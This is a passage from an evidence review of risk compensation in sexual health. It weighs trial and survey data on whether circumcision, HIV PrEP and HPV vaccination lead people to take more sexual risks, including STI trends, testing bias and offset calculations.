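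Some participants also had little protection because they were not taking their pills. In two large PrEP trials among African women, blood tests detected the drug in only 24% and 29% of participants. The pills gave women who did not take them no reason to feel safer, so their behaviour cannot show how regular PrEP users would act.

### PROUD

PROUD was the only trial in the review in which one group knew it was receiving PrEP and the other knew it was not. It enrolled 544 men who have sex with men in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to start PrEP immediately or after a delay. Those who started immediately had 86% fewer HIV infections. As in the circumcision trials, this figure already includes the effect of any riskier sex.

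The evidence on behaviour was mixed. In a questionnaire after one year, the two groups reported similar total numbers of partners over the previous three months, but more men in the immediate group reported receptive anal sex without a condom with at least ten partners. This kind of sex carries a high risk of HIV, so the difference matters more than a similar increase in less risky sex would.

The groups had similar rates of bacterial STIs. PrEP does not prevent these infections, so their rates provide a check on reported behaviour, much as pedestrian deaths do in studies of seat belts. O Murchu and colleagues consider STIs the most reliable indicator because infections do not depend on what people remember or admit. But similar overall rates could hide more frequent infections among a small number of men.

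Rojas Castro and colleagues report that about half of the 41 PROUD participants interviewed said they had taken more risks. All of them had already had some sex without condoms, and they described PrEP as filling a gap in their protection or adding another layer. Half is a substantial share, though the paper describes it as "only half". The interviews are good evidence that compensation occurs, but they do not show how much of the benefit was lost.

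A rough calculation suggests that riskier behaviour offset little of the drug's protection. Doctors prescribed enough pills to cover 88% of the time that men in the immediate group spent in the trial. If the men took those pills as directed, and daily use cuts the risk of infection by 96% to 99%, HIV infections should have fallen by about 84% to 87% with no change in behaviour, and they fell by 86%.

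The trial was too small to rule out a larger loss, since its margin of error runs from a 53% to a 96% reduction. If the direct effect was 86% and the true reduction only 53%, the offset share was nearly 40%. But exposure to HIV would have to rise about sevenfold to cancel an 86% reduction, and nothing in the behaviour or STI results suggests a change that large.

### Counselling, volunteers and uncertain protection

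The trials gave participants much more support than most people receive. At Orange Farm, each visit included 15 to 20 minutes of counselling, and in Kisumu the men had individual counselling and HIV tests at six follow-up visits. The circumcised and control groups both received this support, so it does not explain the reduction in HIV, but it could have prevented risk compensation by reminding circumcised men that they were only partly protected. *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings*, by a group of modellers and other experts, accepts this possibility.

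The Malawi result reduces this concern, because its circumcised men received only a short explanation, with no surgery or regular counselling. But they had been circumcised long before and may not have felt that their bodies had changed. *Learning That Circumcision Is Protective against HIV* argues that compensation could do more harm where traditional surgeons perform the operation. These surgeons seldom offer advice on HIV, and some leave part of the foreskin, which reduces the protection.

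Trial researchers also had to tell volunteers that nobody yet knew whether circumcision worked. Someone who is unsure whether a measure protects him has less reason to change his behaviour than someone who knows it does. By the end of the interviews, three-quarters of the Kisumu men believed that circumcision was protective, but their belief may still have been weaker than the confidence that follows an official campaign.

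The health research organisation FHI 360 (2024) describes a later cohort study in the same part of Kenya, conducted after the trials had established the benefit. It followed about 1,600 newly circumcised men and about 1,600 uncircumcised men for 24 months. The share who thought they were at high risk of HIV fell from 30% to 14% among the circumcised men and from 24% to 21% among the uncircumcised men. Risky behaviour fell by similar amounts in both groups, and condom use rose more among the circumcised men, who should have become less careful if perceived risk strongly controlled behaviour.

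These men chose whether to be circumcised, so self-selection could hide some risk compensation. A man who decides to have the surgery may also be planning to take better care of himself in other ways. The study is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial, but it is a better test of how men respond when they are confident in their protection.

Follow-up in Rakai after the trial gave a similar result. According to the Guttmacher Institute's *Cohort of Circumcised Men Shows No Evidence Of 'Risk Compensation'*, condom use declined over three years by similar amounts among circumcised and uncircumcised men. Without the uncircumcised group, researchers might have mistaken this decline for risk compensation.

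In *When I Was Circumcised I Was Taught Certain Things*, by Riess, Achieng' and colleagues, most of 30 circumcised men in Kisumu said their behaviour had not changed or had become safer, while a minority reported taking more risks. The average change in behaviour can therefore be close to zero even if some men become more careful and others take more risks and lose part of their protection.

Volunteers may also differ from the wider population in how much they can compensate. People who rarely use condoms cannot reduce their condom use much. In Malawi, men used condoms in only about 11% of recent sex acts, and all the men interviewed from PROUD had sex without condoms before starting PrEP. Such men could still have more sex or more partners, but people who had relied on condoms might change their behaviour more.

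Surveys of the general population do not rely on trial volunteers. *Evidence that promotion of male circumcision did not lead to sexual risk* (Shi, Li and Dushoff, 2017) compared circumcised and uncircumcised men in ten African countries before and after the World Health Organization began promoting circumcision, and found no evidence that the campaign led to risk compensation. By contrast, *A comparison of sexual risk behaviours and HIV seroprevalence* found that circumcised men in Uganda were less likely to use condoms with their last partner outside marriage in 2011 than in 2004, while uncircumcised men showed no similar decline. Other risky behaviours did not change significantly, and circumcised men were still less likely to have HIV than uncircumcised men.

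The review *Understanding the Evolving Role of Voluntary Medical Male Circumcision* describes similarly mixed results from later studies, although a pooled analysis of trials and cohorts found no risk compensation for at least two years after surgery. It adds that some women who know about the benefit may see themselves as at lower risk, use condoms less or have more partners. A trial that follows only men would miss much of this response.

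The modelling group found that risk compensation would have little effect on HIV in the whole population if only circumcised men and their partners took more risks. If everyone did, including uncircumcised men who had gained no protection, much of the benefit could disappear. Such a general increase in risk-taking would be hard to detect in a randomised trial within one community, because it would affect both groups.

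The trials and later studies make a large offset unlikely for circumcision, at least where men receive some advice with the surgery. The evidence for PrEP is more limited, because only PROUD compared people who knew they had it with people who knew they did not. Men in PROUD's deferred group also knew that they would get PrEP later, so some may have been unusually careful while they waited, which would have exaggerated any compensation. Once PrEP became generally available, users could be far more confident than trial participants that it worked, and many had less support.

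## PrEP in everyday use, condoms and other infections

When PrEP moved from trials into ordinary clinics, the people taking it knew they had the real drug and that it worked. Condom use then fell sharply in several cities. This is the clearest case in health of people taking more risks after gaining protection, yet HIV diagnoses fell in the same places. Other STIs, which PrEP does not prevent, did not show the same decline.

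### Condom use in Sydney and Melbourne

In March 2016, New South Wales and Victoria, Australia's two most populous states, began public programmes that enrolled more than 10,000 people on PrEP. *Community-level changes in condom use and uptake of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis* (Holt, Lea and colleagues, 2018) tracked the effects through yearly surveys of gay and bisexual men in Sydney and Melbourne. Recruiters approached men at gay venues and festivals, and a smaller number answered online. Between 2013 and 2017, nearly 17,000 respondents reported sex with a casual male partner in the previous six months.

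PrEP use among HIV-negative men rose from 2% to 24% over those years, according to *A pill that protects people from HIV*, a news report on the study. The table shows what men did with casual partners.

| Share of all men with casual partners | 2013 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used condoms every time | 46% | 42% | 31% |
| Had sex without condoms, taking PrEP | 1% | 5% | 16% |
| Had sex without condoms, not taking PrEP and not known to have HIV | 30% | 31% | 29% |

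Condom use had been falling in both cities for more than 15 years, as HIV testing and treatment improved and more men chose partners of the same HIV status. PrEP can't have caused much of the decline before the large PrEP programmes began. aidsmap's *Long term decline in consistent condom use among Australian gay men* reports that in surveys from that time, only 4% of men who had sex without condoms with casual partners mentioned PrEP as a way of reducing their risk.

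Condom use fell much faster in 2017, however. It had fallen by four percentage points between 2013 and 2016, and at that pace it would have been about 41% in 2017, but it was 31%. Different men answer each year, so one survey could be misleading, but Holt and colleagues adjusted for changes in who took part. The ten-point gap is hard to explain without PrEP, which thousands of men started taking just as the gap opened.

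HIV diagnoses among men who have sex with men fell by 16% in Victoria and 11% in New South Wales between 2016 and 2017, the largest annual falls of the period. Testing and treatment had been improving for years without producing falls of this size.

### Men who were not taking PrEP

Martin Holt said in the news report that he was not much worried about men on PrEP, because the drug works so well. He was more concerned that other men would give up condoms because they assumed their partners were taking it. Those men would be more exposed to HIV without taking PrEP themselves.

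His survey seemed to show this happening. Among men who were not on PrEP and not known to have HIV, consistent condom use fell from 49% to 40%, and the share having sex without condoms rose from 30% to 39%. Holt and colleagues call this community-level risk compensation. Haire (2018), in *Fewer men who have sex with men are using condoms*, wrote instead that the share of unprotected men was roughly unchanged, at 29%. Both are correct, because the same 1,166 men made up 29% of everyone with casual partners in 2017 and 39% of those not on PrEP.

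The second comparison can also be misleading, because the group of men not on PrEP shrinks as others start it. In a group of 100 men, for example, 50 might always use condoms, 30 might not, and 20 might have no anal sex with casual partners. If 17 of the condom users start PrEP and stop using condoms, 83 men remain off PrEP. Of those 83, 40% always use condoms, compared with 50% of the original group, and 36% have sex without condoms, compared with 30%. These figures are close to the Australian ones, although none of the 83 men has changed his behaviour.

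There is reason to think that some men not on PrEP did change their condom use. The first programmes aimed at men who were already having sex without condoms, so most new PrEP users probably came from that group. If so, other men must have given up condoms to keep the number having sex without condoms or PrEP steady. In San Francisco, PrEP use rose from zero to 9.6% between 2011 and 2014, while consistent condom use fell by 13 percentage points, more than PrEP users alone could account for. Part of that fall may have continued an older trend. Surveys that question different men each year cannot settle whether men off PrEP changed. In a news report on the Australian study, Vogt quotes a team member as saying that the data "suggest but don't prove" such a change.

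PrEP has since reached many more of the men at risk. In New South Wales, its use among men reporting high-risk behaviour rose from 3% in 2015 to 67% in 2020 and then levelled off, according to *Progress towards the UNAIDS 2030 HIV prevention target in New South Wales* (2025). NSW Health's *NSW HIV Strategy 2021–2025* (2026) puts the latest figure at 78% of HIV-negative men who have sex without condoms with casual partners, against a target of 90%. Condom use has kept falling in Western Australia, where consistent use with casual partners dropped from 40% in 2014 to about 14% in 2023, according to figures presented by Holt (2025).

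HIV has not rebounded. Australia recorded 757 diagnoses in 2024, 27% fewer than a decade earlier, according to AAP's *Australia nears an end to HIV after 40 years of testing*. Diagnoses fell by 53% among people born in Australia but did not fall among people born overseas, so a national total can fall even when some groups gain little. HIV Prevention England's *Provisional data show a drop in new HIV diagnoses in 2025* (2026) reports a provisional 13% fall in England in one year. None of these figures isolates the effect of PrEP, but they count against the fear that lower condom use would outweigh it.

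That could change if men stopped taking PrEP without going back to condoms, a point that i-Base, an HIV information service, made about the Australian results.

### Behaviour after starting PrEP

Studies that follow the same PrEP users over time avoid the problem of a changing group. *Effects of Pre-exposure Prophylaxis for the Prevention of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection* (Traeger, Schroeder and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 17 studies of men who have sex with men and transgender women, excluding blinded trials. One was PROUD, and nearly all the others had no comparison group.

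None of the studies found a significant rise in the share of men having any sex without condoms. This measure can miss risk compensation, because many of the men had not always used condoms before they started PrEP. A man who goes from using condoms half the time to never using them counts as having sex without them both before and after. Studies that measured how often men had sex without condoms, or with how many partners, were more likely to find a change. At a Seattle clinic, the share who never used condoms rose from 10% to 24% in nine months. Among 188 patients in San Francisco, condom use fell in 41%, rose in 3% and did not change in the rest.

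Kumar, Haderxhanaj and Spicknall (2021), in *Reviewing PrEP's Effect on STI Incidence*, found the same split. All four studies that measured how often men had sex without condoms found an increase, and in one the rate more than doubled. Only three of the seven studies that measured the share of men having any sex without condoms found a significant increase. The number of partners fell significantly in three of seven studies and did not rise significantly in any.

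The fall in partners could be a result of counselling, which every study provided, or of people qualifying for PrEP during an unusually active period that would probably have ended anyway. Three studies in the review compared men on PrEP with men who were not. In two of them, including the blinded iPrEx trial, sex without condoms fell by similar amounts in both groups. Only the third showed signs of risk compensation. Receptive anal sex without condoms rose by 25% among men on PrEP and did not change among the others. The men on PrEP also had more partners with HIV, while the others had fewer.

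Two more recent randomised trials had different results. In *Tenofovir to Prevent HIV Infection in Western China* (2025), the group assigned to PrEP took slightly more sexual risks during follow-up. *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers* (2025), a trial in Dakar, found no evidence that PrEP reduced condom use with clients. Senegal gives registered sex workers free condoms and advises PrEP users to keep using them, which may help explain the difference.

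Overall, PrEP users do seem to use condoms less, and the change is mostly in how often they use them.

### How much extra exposure would cancel the benefit

If a drug cuts the chance of infection per exposure by 90%, a user would need ten times as many exposures to face the same total risk as before. In general, if the drug cuts the chance by a fraction d, the number of exposures would have to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − d) to offset the benefit. This assumes that total risk rises in proportion to the number of exposures, which is roughly true while the total risk is small.

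| Cut in risk per exposure | Exposures needed to cancel the benefit | Offset share if exposures double |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times as many | 100% |
| 75% | 4 times as many | 33% |
| 90% | 10 times as many | 11% |
| 99% | 100 times as many | 1% |

Kumar and colleagues report that daily PrEP reduces the risk of HIV infection by more than 90%, and Haire puts the figure at 99% for people who take it consistently. The largest increase in Kumar and colleagues' review, to 2.14 times the earlier rate of sex without condoms, would therefore offset at most about 13% of the benefit. Doubling exposure would cancel about two-thirds of the benefit of a measure that cuts risk by 60%, as circumcision did at Orange Farm, but very little of the benefit of consistent PrEP use.

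The loss is greater for a man who always used condoms before. If condoms had been preventing 80% of his risk, giving them up multiplies his exposure by five, half the break-even level for a 90% effective drug. His risk still falls by half, but it would have fallen by 90% if he had kept using condoms, so the offset share is 44%. With a 99% effective drug, it would be 4%.

Missed pills make these figures less reassuring. *Estimating prevention-effective adherence to HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis* surveyed 792 PrEP users who had recently had sex without condoms with casual partners, and 24.5% had done so at least once while unprotected because of missed doses. In the example above, a man who gives up condoms and then stops taking his pills faces five times his original risk.

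PrEP does not reduce the risk per exposure for men who have never taken it, so more exposure raises their risk of infection unless enough of their partners are protected. The break-even point for a whole community therefore depends on who changes behaviour as well as how much. Holt and colleagues warned that earlier forecasts may have overstated the benefit of PrEP, because the forecasts allowed for less condom use among PrEP users but not among other men.

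Lenacapavir, a six-monthly injection, should reduce the problem of missed pills and raise the break-even point for people who would otherwise take tablets irregularly. But users who visit a clinic only for their injections may have half as many STI tests as people who collect pills every three months.

### Why other infections can rise while HIV falls

Condoms reduce the spread of gonorrhoea, chlamydia and syphilis as well as HIV. When a PrEP user stops using condoms, the drug replaces only their protection against HIV. If his exposure to both HIV and gonorrhoea doubles, a 90% effective drug cuts his HIV risk to a fifth of what it was, but his gonorrhoea risk doubles. The offset share is undefined for gonorrhoea because PrEP has no direct effect on it.

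*Low incidence of HIV infection and decreasing incidence of sexually transmitted infections* covers 4,620 PrEP users in Germany. Doctors diagnosed four HIV infections in 5,132 person-years, or about 0.08 per 100 people a year, and one of the four men had probably caught the virus before starting PrEP. The rate for other STIs was 55 per 100 people a year, roughly 700 times as high.

These infections are like pedestrian deaths in the seat belt studies, a harm that the protection cannot prevent but that riskier behaviour can increase. The 2018 review by Traeger and colleagues found that the odds of a rectal chlamydia diagnosis were 59% higher after men started PrEP. The odds of a diagnosis of any bacterial STI were 24% higher, with a margin of error that just included zero. In studies that ended in 2016 or later, the increase was 47%, possibly because men had come to trust the drug.

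Self-selection can produce much larger differences. An earlier analysis found that men in PrEP studies were 11 to 45 times as likely to have an STI as men in other studies. Most of that gap must have existed before the men started PrEP, since PrEP programmes recruit people at high risk.

*Oral preexposure prophylaxis use and the risk of bacterial sexually transmitted infections* points out that STIs were also increasing before PrEP became available. *Beyond behavioural change* (2025) attributes the wider decline in condom use partly to less fear of HIV, but also to smaller condom campaigns and changing social norms. If PrEP use and gonorrhoea are both rising in a country, that is therefore little evidence that one caused the other.

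### How testing raises the number of infections found

PrEP users usually see a clinician every three months and have STI tests at the same visit. Many infections cause no symptoms and may clear up unnoticed, so people who are tested more often will have more recorded infections even if they don't catch more.

Suppose 100 men each catch one symptomless infection a year, which lasts six months without treatment. A single annual test will find about 50 of the infections, because the other half will have cleared or not yet begun. Testing every three months will find all 100, so recorded infections double even though nobody's behaviour has changed. Among the German PrEP users, screening people without symptoms found 66% of the syphilis cases, 56% of the chlamydia and 50% of the gonorrhoea.

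In *Association of HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis With Incidence of Sexually Transmitted Infections*, Traeger, Cornelisse and colleagues (2019) tried to remove this bias. They analysed data from 2,981 people, nearly all gay or bisexual men, in PrEPX, the large PrEP programme in Victoria. Among the 1,378 who also had test results from the year before enrolment, the rate of STIs rose from 69.5 to 98.4 per 100 person-years, an increase of 41%. When the researchers adjusted for how often each person was tested, the increase was 12%.

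Some of these people had already been taking PrEP when they enrolled, which would hide part of any change. Among first-time users, STI diagnoses rose by 71%, while the number of tests per person rose from 8.5 to 12.9 a year. Adjusting for testing reduced the increase to 21%. The adjusted increase was 38% for chlamydia, but gonorrhoea and syphilis showed no clear change.

A Danish study, *Questioning risk compensation*, followed 1,326 people in the Copenhagen area and found an even larger testing effect. Tests rose from 7,936 before PrEP to 23,654 afterwards.

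| Comparison | Change in STIs before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| PrEPX, everyone with earlier tests | +41% | +12% |
| PrEPX, first-time PrEP users | +71% | +21% |
| Denmark, before and after PrEP | +115% | +35% |

Adjusting for testing can remove too little or too much of the increase in infections. Some men have extra tests because they have symptoms or because a partner has told them about an infection. These tests are partly a result of riskier sex, so adjusting for them may remove some of the real increase. The before-and-after design can also hide an increase if men seek PrEP just after an infection has frightened them, because the earlier rate will then be unusually high. Neither study had a group that did not take PrEP, so neither can separate the drug's effect from a general rise in STIs.

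A better approach is to test everyone on the same schedule, whether or not they take PrEP. *HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Does Not Increase Gonorrhea and Chlamydia Incidence* (2025) tested young Black and Hispanic men in Los Angeles every six months. While on PrEP, they had sex without condoms with about 2.5 more partners per six months, but had no more gonorrhoea or chlamydia. The men also had extra tests through their PrEP care, so prompt treatment may have prevented some infections from spreading. *HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis was associated with no impact on sexually transmitted infection* compared how many German PrEP users and non-users had an infection at one point in time. After adjustment, infection was 10% more common among users, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

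*A Prospective Incidence Study on Sexually Transmitted Infections and HIV* (2026) reports on 1,017 men tested every three months. Rectal chlamydia affected 35% of PrEP users and 21% of other men. Unequal testing in the study cannot explain this difference, but men already at higher risk may have been more likely to choose PrEP. Over the year of regular testing, however, new chlamydia cases fell by 24% and gonorrhoea by 26%, while syphilis did not change.

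Frequent testing can therefore raise the number of recorded infections at first and lower the number of actual infections later, because people who know they are infected get treated and stop passing the infection on. Kumar and colleagues describe a model in which this effect outweighs the drop in condom use. In the model, if more than 60% of eligible men took PrEP and their condom use halved, gonorrhoea and chlamydia would fall by at least 30% to 50%. But the model assumed that every PrEP user had STI tests twice a year. In Baltimore, only about half of PrEP patients had rectal tests for gonorrhoea and chlamydia at the recommended visits, so the real benefit would probably be smaller.

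The studies that adjust for testing suggest that STIs rise by perhaps 10% to 35% among people who start PrEP, though some find no rise. If exposure to HIV also rose by 35%, a 90% reduction in risk would shrink to about 86.5%.

The antibiotic doxycycline, taken shortly after sex to prevent bacterial STIs, can now reduce some of this harm. This practice is known as doxyPEP. After Australia introduced guidance on it, syphilis and chlamydia fell substantially among men who have sex with men, according to aidsmap's *DoxyPEP linked to reduction in syphilis and chlamydia among gay men* (2026). Gonorrhoea did not fall in the same way. The data came from a national network of clinics, so they reflect ordinary use, but they cannot show whether doxyPEP users took more risks.

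### Less condom use as a benefit

An offset share measures the protection people lose by changing their behaviour, but not what they gain. Henderson's point about drivers who save time is stronger for PrEP, because many users want sex without condoms.

Haire argues that a fall in condom use among PrEP users is predictable and acceptable. Condoms reduce pleasure for many men, require an erection and work well only if people use them correctly every time. The insertive partner also decides whether to wear one. A receptive partner can take a pill without anyone's cooperation, hours before sex, when careful decisions are easier. PrEP can also relieve the fear of HIV, which benefits even people whose behaviour stays the same.

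On this view, a man may reasonably prefer an 80% reduction in his risk of HIV without condoms to a 90% reduction with them. The offset share would be 11%, but he would consider himself better off. The argument is convincing for a well-informed adult who mostly bears the consequences himself. It is weaker if he misunderstands the protection. In a study cited in the Chinese trial's report, 30% of PrEP users overestimated how well it worked against other STIs.

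The benefit of PrEP may also go to someone other than the person taking it. *Intensive longitudinal follow-up of cisgender and transgender women engaged in sex work* followed a small group for three months after they started PrEP. Their recorded condom use did not change significantly, but in interviews many said they had used condoms less often with clients, mainly because they could earn more that way. A sex worker may welcome the extra income, or may find it harder to refuse sex without a condom when a client knows about PrEP.

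Some of the harm also falls on sexual partners. A man can pass on gonorrhoea or syphilis without knowing he has it, to a partner who agreed to sex without condoms only because HIV seemed unlikely. In HCPLive's *Introduction of PrEP Coincides With Drop in Condom Use*, the HIV researcher Nittaya Phanuphak warns that gay and bisexual men may worry less about STIs because they seldom suffer the most serious consequences. But some bisexual men have female partners, and STIs can cause pelvic inflammatory disease or infertility in women.

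Antibiotic use among PrEP users can also harm people who never took PrEP, because it gives bacteria more chances to become resistant. PrEPX participants had 92 STI diagnoses per 100 person-years, or almost one infection to treat per person each year. Frequent screening adds to antibiotic use by finding infections that might have cleared up untreated, and doxyPEP adds doses for people who have no infection.

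These harms are a reason to manage STIs better, but a weak reason to withhold a drug that prevents HIV. In PrEPX, a quarter of the participants had 76% of the STIs. After adjustment for other behaviour, a person's number of partners and participation in group sex predicted infection, but reported condom use did not. Traeger and colleagues therefore recommend frequent testing and other preventive measures for people with repeated infections, which could reduce the harm to partners without requiring every PrEP user to go back to using condoms.

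## HPV vaccination and sexual behaviour

Human papillomavirus (HPV) is a very common sexually transmitted virus. Most infections clear up by themselves, but lasting infection with some types causes most cervical cancer. In 2006, Canada and 48 other countries licensed a vaccine against four types of the virus. Two of these types cause about 70% of cervical cancers, and the other two cause most genital warts.

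The vaccine works best if people receive it before they first have sex. Many countries therefore offer it to girls aged 9 to 13, and some now offer it to boys too. Some parents and religious leaders feared that it would encourage these children to have sex earlier or take more risks. Several Roman Catholic bishops in Canada, for example, argued that vaccination in schools would suggest to pupils that early sex was acceptable.

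In several surveys, between 16% and 26% of parents worried that vaccination would lead their child to take more sexual risks, but only 3% to 6% gave this as a reason for refusing the vaccine. In *Will HPV vaccination cause sexual disinhibition?*, Brewer reported even less concern in American studies, at 6% to 12%. He noted that the two studies suggesting widespread concern had relied on impressions from interviews.

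The HPV vaccine does not prevent pregnancy or other STIs, so parents mainly feared that riskier sex would expose their daughters to those harms, not that it would cancel the vaccine's protection. Researchers can therefore test for risk compensation by measuring pregnancies and other STIs.

### From vaccination to riskier sex

Brewer, a psychologist, argues that risk compensation after HPV vaccination would require several unlikely steps. A girl must know that the vaccine protects her against a sexually transmitted infection. She must also have been avoiding sex, or using condoms, partly because she feared that infection. Then she must feel safer after vaccination and act on that feeling.

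Many adolescents do not know how sex, HPV and cervical cancer are connected. Brewer reports that people do not naturally make the connection and find it hard to believe. Vaccination does not seem to teach adolescents much about it either. In a Dutch survey of 16- and 17-year-olds, vaccinated and unvaccinated girls had similar knowledge of HPV and how it spreads.

Fear of HPV is also unlikely to have kept many girls from having sex. Cervical cancer usually develops years after infection, while pregnancy is a much more immediate worry. Leidner, Chesson and Talih, in *HPV vaccine status and sexual behavior among young sexually-active women in the US*, accept that the vaccine could plausibly affect behaviour, but expect advances against HIV to change people's sense of danger much more.

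A girl might still take more risks if she wrongly believed that the vaccine protected her against every STI. Studies published in 2012 found little sign of this belief. Vaccinated girls thought they were less likely to catch HPV but not other STIs, and most still saw a need for safer sex. Mayhew and colleagues later followed vaccinated young women, some of whom held the mistaken belief. Among those aged 16 to 21, women who held the belief had 87% lower odds of starting to have sex in the next six months. The margin of error was wide, and the belief probably did not make them more cautious, but risk compensation theory predicts higher odds.

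Adolescents who feel safer after vaccination may still not change their sexual behaviour. Brewer argues that the expected benefits of sex and the behaviour of friends matter much more to adolescents than perceived risk. In the survey *Human Papillomavirus (HPV) Vaccination and Adolescent Girls' Knowledge and Sexuality in Western Uganda*, neither vaccination nor perceived sexual risk predicted when girls intended to start having sex, which fits this view.

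Brewer wrote before anyone had data on behaviour after HPV vaccination, so he drew on a study he had helped conduct of vaccination against tick-borne Lyme disease in adults. Over 18 months, vaccinated people's perceived risk dropped steeply, but they cut back slightly on only one of five other precautions, wearing light-coloured clothes to make ticks easier to see. Before vaccination they had worn such clothes more often than other people, and afterwards they wore them about as often. The drop in perceived risk did not explain this change. The study is evidence that people can feel safer without behaving differently, but adults gain little by wearing darker clothes, so the result may not apply to sexual behaviour.

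Vaccination could still affect behaviour even though this chain has weak links. A girl might take her parents' consent to the vaccine as permission to have sex, even if her perceived risk did not change. That would not strictly be risk compensation, but it would worry parents just as much. Studies of what girls did after vaccination cover both possibilities.

### Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated girls

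*Sexual Activity–Related Outcomes After Human Papillomavirus Vaccination of 11- to 12-Year-Olds* (Bednarczyk, Davis and colleagues, 2012) used medical records because girls might not answer questions about sex accurately. The study followed 1,398 girls in a large American health plan for up to three years, including 493 who had received the HPV vaccine at age 11 or 12. The main outcome combined tests for pregnancy or STIs, diagnoses of either, and advice about contraception.

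After adjustment, this combined outcome was 29% more common among vaccinated girls, with a margin of error from 8% less common to 80% more. Bednarczyk and colleagues concluded that vaccination was not associated with more sexual activity, and later writers often cited the study as evidence of no effect. It is weak evidence for that, because the estimate was an increase and the study could not rule out a large one.

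The combined outcome is also a poor measure of risk because it includes advice about contraception. A girl who asks for such advice may be having sex or planning to, but she is also taking precautions. This advice was about 2.3 times as common among vaccinated girls, although chance could explain this difference too. Rates of diagnosed pregnancy and chlamydia each differed between the two groups by less than one case per 1,000 girls a year.

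A much larger study shows how self-selection can look like risk compensation. *Incidence of sexually transmitted infections after human papillomavirus vaccination among adolescent females* (Jena et al., 2015) used American insurance claims to compare 21,610 vaccinated girls with 186,501 unvaccinated girls, all aged 12 to 18.

| Girls with an STI, per 1,000 | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
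| Year before vaccination | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Year after vaccination | 6.8 | 4.2 |

After adjustment, vaccinated girls had 37% higher odds of an STI than unvaccinated girls in the year before vaccination, when the vaccine could not have affected them, and 50% higher odds in the year after. Girls who are already having sex have more reason to seek the vaccine, and doctors are more likely to recommend it to patients they believe are sexually active.

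STIs became more common among both vaccinated and unvaccinated girls as they grew older. Jena and colleagues found that the odds of infection rose 5% more among vaccinated girls, with a margin of error from a 20% smaller rise to a 38% larger one. The results were similar for girls aged 12 to 14 and 15 to 18. Comparing the increases gives much better evidence than comparing the groups only after vaccination, but the study covers a single year. Few girls vaccinated at 12 would have caught an STI by 13, even if the vaccine later changed how they behaved.

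Self-selection also distorts surveys, and can do so in either direction. Vaccinated students in Sweden were more likely to report a one-night stand, but 62% of the students in the survey had first had sex before vaccination. In other surveys, vaccinated women were more likely to use condoms. The vaccine probably did not cause this, because people who look after one part of their health often look after others. This tendency could hide some risk compensation.

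The most notable contrary evidence is *Changes in (risk) behavior and HPV knowledge among Dutch girls eligible for HPV vaccination*, which surveyed 2,989 girls every six months for two years. Vaccinated girls had 19% higher odds of being sexually active, and the gap widened slightly over time. They were also less likely to use condoms with a steady partner.

A widening gap is harder to attribute to differences that existed before vaccination, although the two groups can also diverge for other reasons. For example, vaccinated girls drank alcohol more often, and more of them lived in towns. They were also more likely to use contraceptives, which may explain why they used condoms less with steady partners. They reported slightly fewer lifetime partners, the opposite of what parents feared. Only about 15% of the invited girls took part, and almost half of those dropped out before the last survey.

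A five-year follow-up in Uganda, *Cervical cancer risk perceptions, sexual risk behaviors and sexually transmitted infections*, found that vaccinated young women had first had sex at an average age of 15.5, compared with 16.1 for unvaccinated women. These averages are not adjusted for other differences between the groups. The other behaviours were similar in both groups.

Two other studies were designed to compare more similar groups. In Norway, *An observational study comparing HPV prevalence and type distribution between HPV-vaccinated and -unvaccinated girls* counted girls as vaccinated only if they had received the vaccine at least a year before they first had sex. It found no significant differences in sexual behaviour, but with only 73 unvaccinated girls, it could have missed fairly large ones.

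Leidner and colleagues used a national American survey from 2007 to 2014 and weighted the data so that vaccinated and unvaccinated women matched on age at first sex, education, smoking and other traits. Vaccinated women were no less likely to use condoms and no more likely to have sex more than 52 times a year. Vaccination was associated with having sex more than 12 times a year in some versions of the analysis but not in others. The study covered only women who were already sexually active, so it could not show whether vaccination leads girls to start earlier.

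### Ontario's birth-date cut-off

The strongest study avoids most of this self-selection. In September 2007, Ontario began offering free HPV vaccination to girls in grade 8, when most are 13. Girls born in 1994 or later were eligible, while those born in 1993 or earlier had to pay about $400. Eligibility therefore depended on a girl's birth date rather than on her sexual behaviour or her parents' attitudes.

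*Effect of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination on clinical indicators of sexual behaviour* (Smith, Kaufman and colleagues, 2014) used a regression discontinuity design to compare 128,712 girls eligible for vaccination with 131,781 who were too old. About 51% of the eligible girls received all three doses in grades 8 and 9, compared with fewer than 1% of the others. The study used health records to count pregnancies and STIs other than HPV between grades 10 and 12, and found that 15,441 girls across both groups (5.9%) had at least one.

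In a simple comparison of girls on either side of the cut-off, a difference in age could have looked like an effect of the vaccine. A girl born in early January 1994 was almost the same age as one born in late December 1993, but she was in the school year below. Smith and colleagues counted outcomes by school grade, so they observed the January girl when she was nearly a year older than the December girl had been, and older girls are more likely to be having sex.

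The researchers found that girls born between January and March had a higher risk in every birth year, including the years before the programme, so they adjusted for birth quarter. They also gave more weight to girls born in 1993 and 1994, who were closest to the cut-off.

Pregnancies and STIs were already becoming less common. They affected 6.3% of girls born in 1992, 6.2% of those born in 1993, 5.9% of those born in 1994 and 5.3% of those born in 1995. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the programme would appear to have prevented more than six cases per 1,000 girls. Smith and colleagues estimated that it prevented only 0.25 cases per 1,000, which suggests that the fall was almost entirely part of a wider trend.

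Among girls who received the vaccine because of the programme, there were an estimated 0.6 fewer cases per 1,000, with a margin of error from about 11 fewer to 9 more. In relative terms, their estimated risk was 4% lower, with a margin from 19% lower to 14% higher. Adjusting for neighbourhood income and earlier health records hardly changed the results.

The STI results are less reliable than the pregnancy results. Some doctors probably recorded genital warts under a general code for "other venereal diseases", which the study counted as STIs. The vaccine prevents most warts, so this miscoding would make STIs appear to fall even if girls took more risks. For this reason, Smith and colleagues consider pregnancy the better measure, and it showed almost no change.

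Pregnancy is also an imperfect measure of sexual behaviour, because pregnancies might not rise if vaccinated girls had more sex but also used more contraception, as the Dutch girls did. The study also does not cover behaviour after about age 17, and it could not detect changes too small to affect pregnancies or infections. But it measures two of the harms that parents feared most, in a very large group of girls, and the vaccine programme did not visibly increase either.

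### Provinces and states

British Columbia introduced HPV vaccination in schools in 2008, and 62% to 69% of eligible girls received the vaccine in most years. The province already ran a large anonymous survey of pupils every five or six years, so researchers could compare girls' answers from before and after the programme began.

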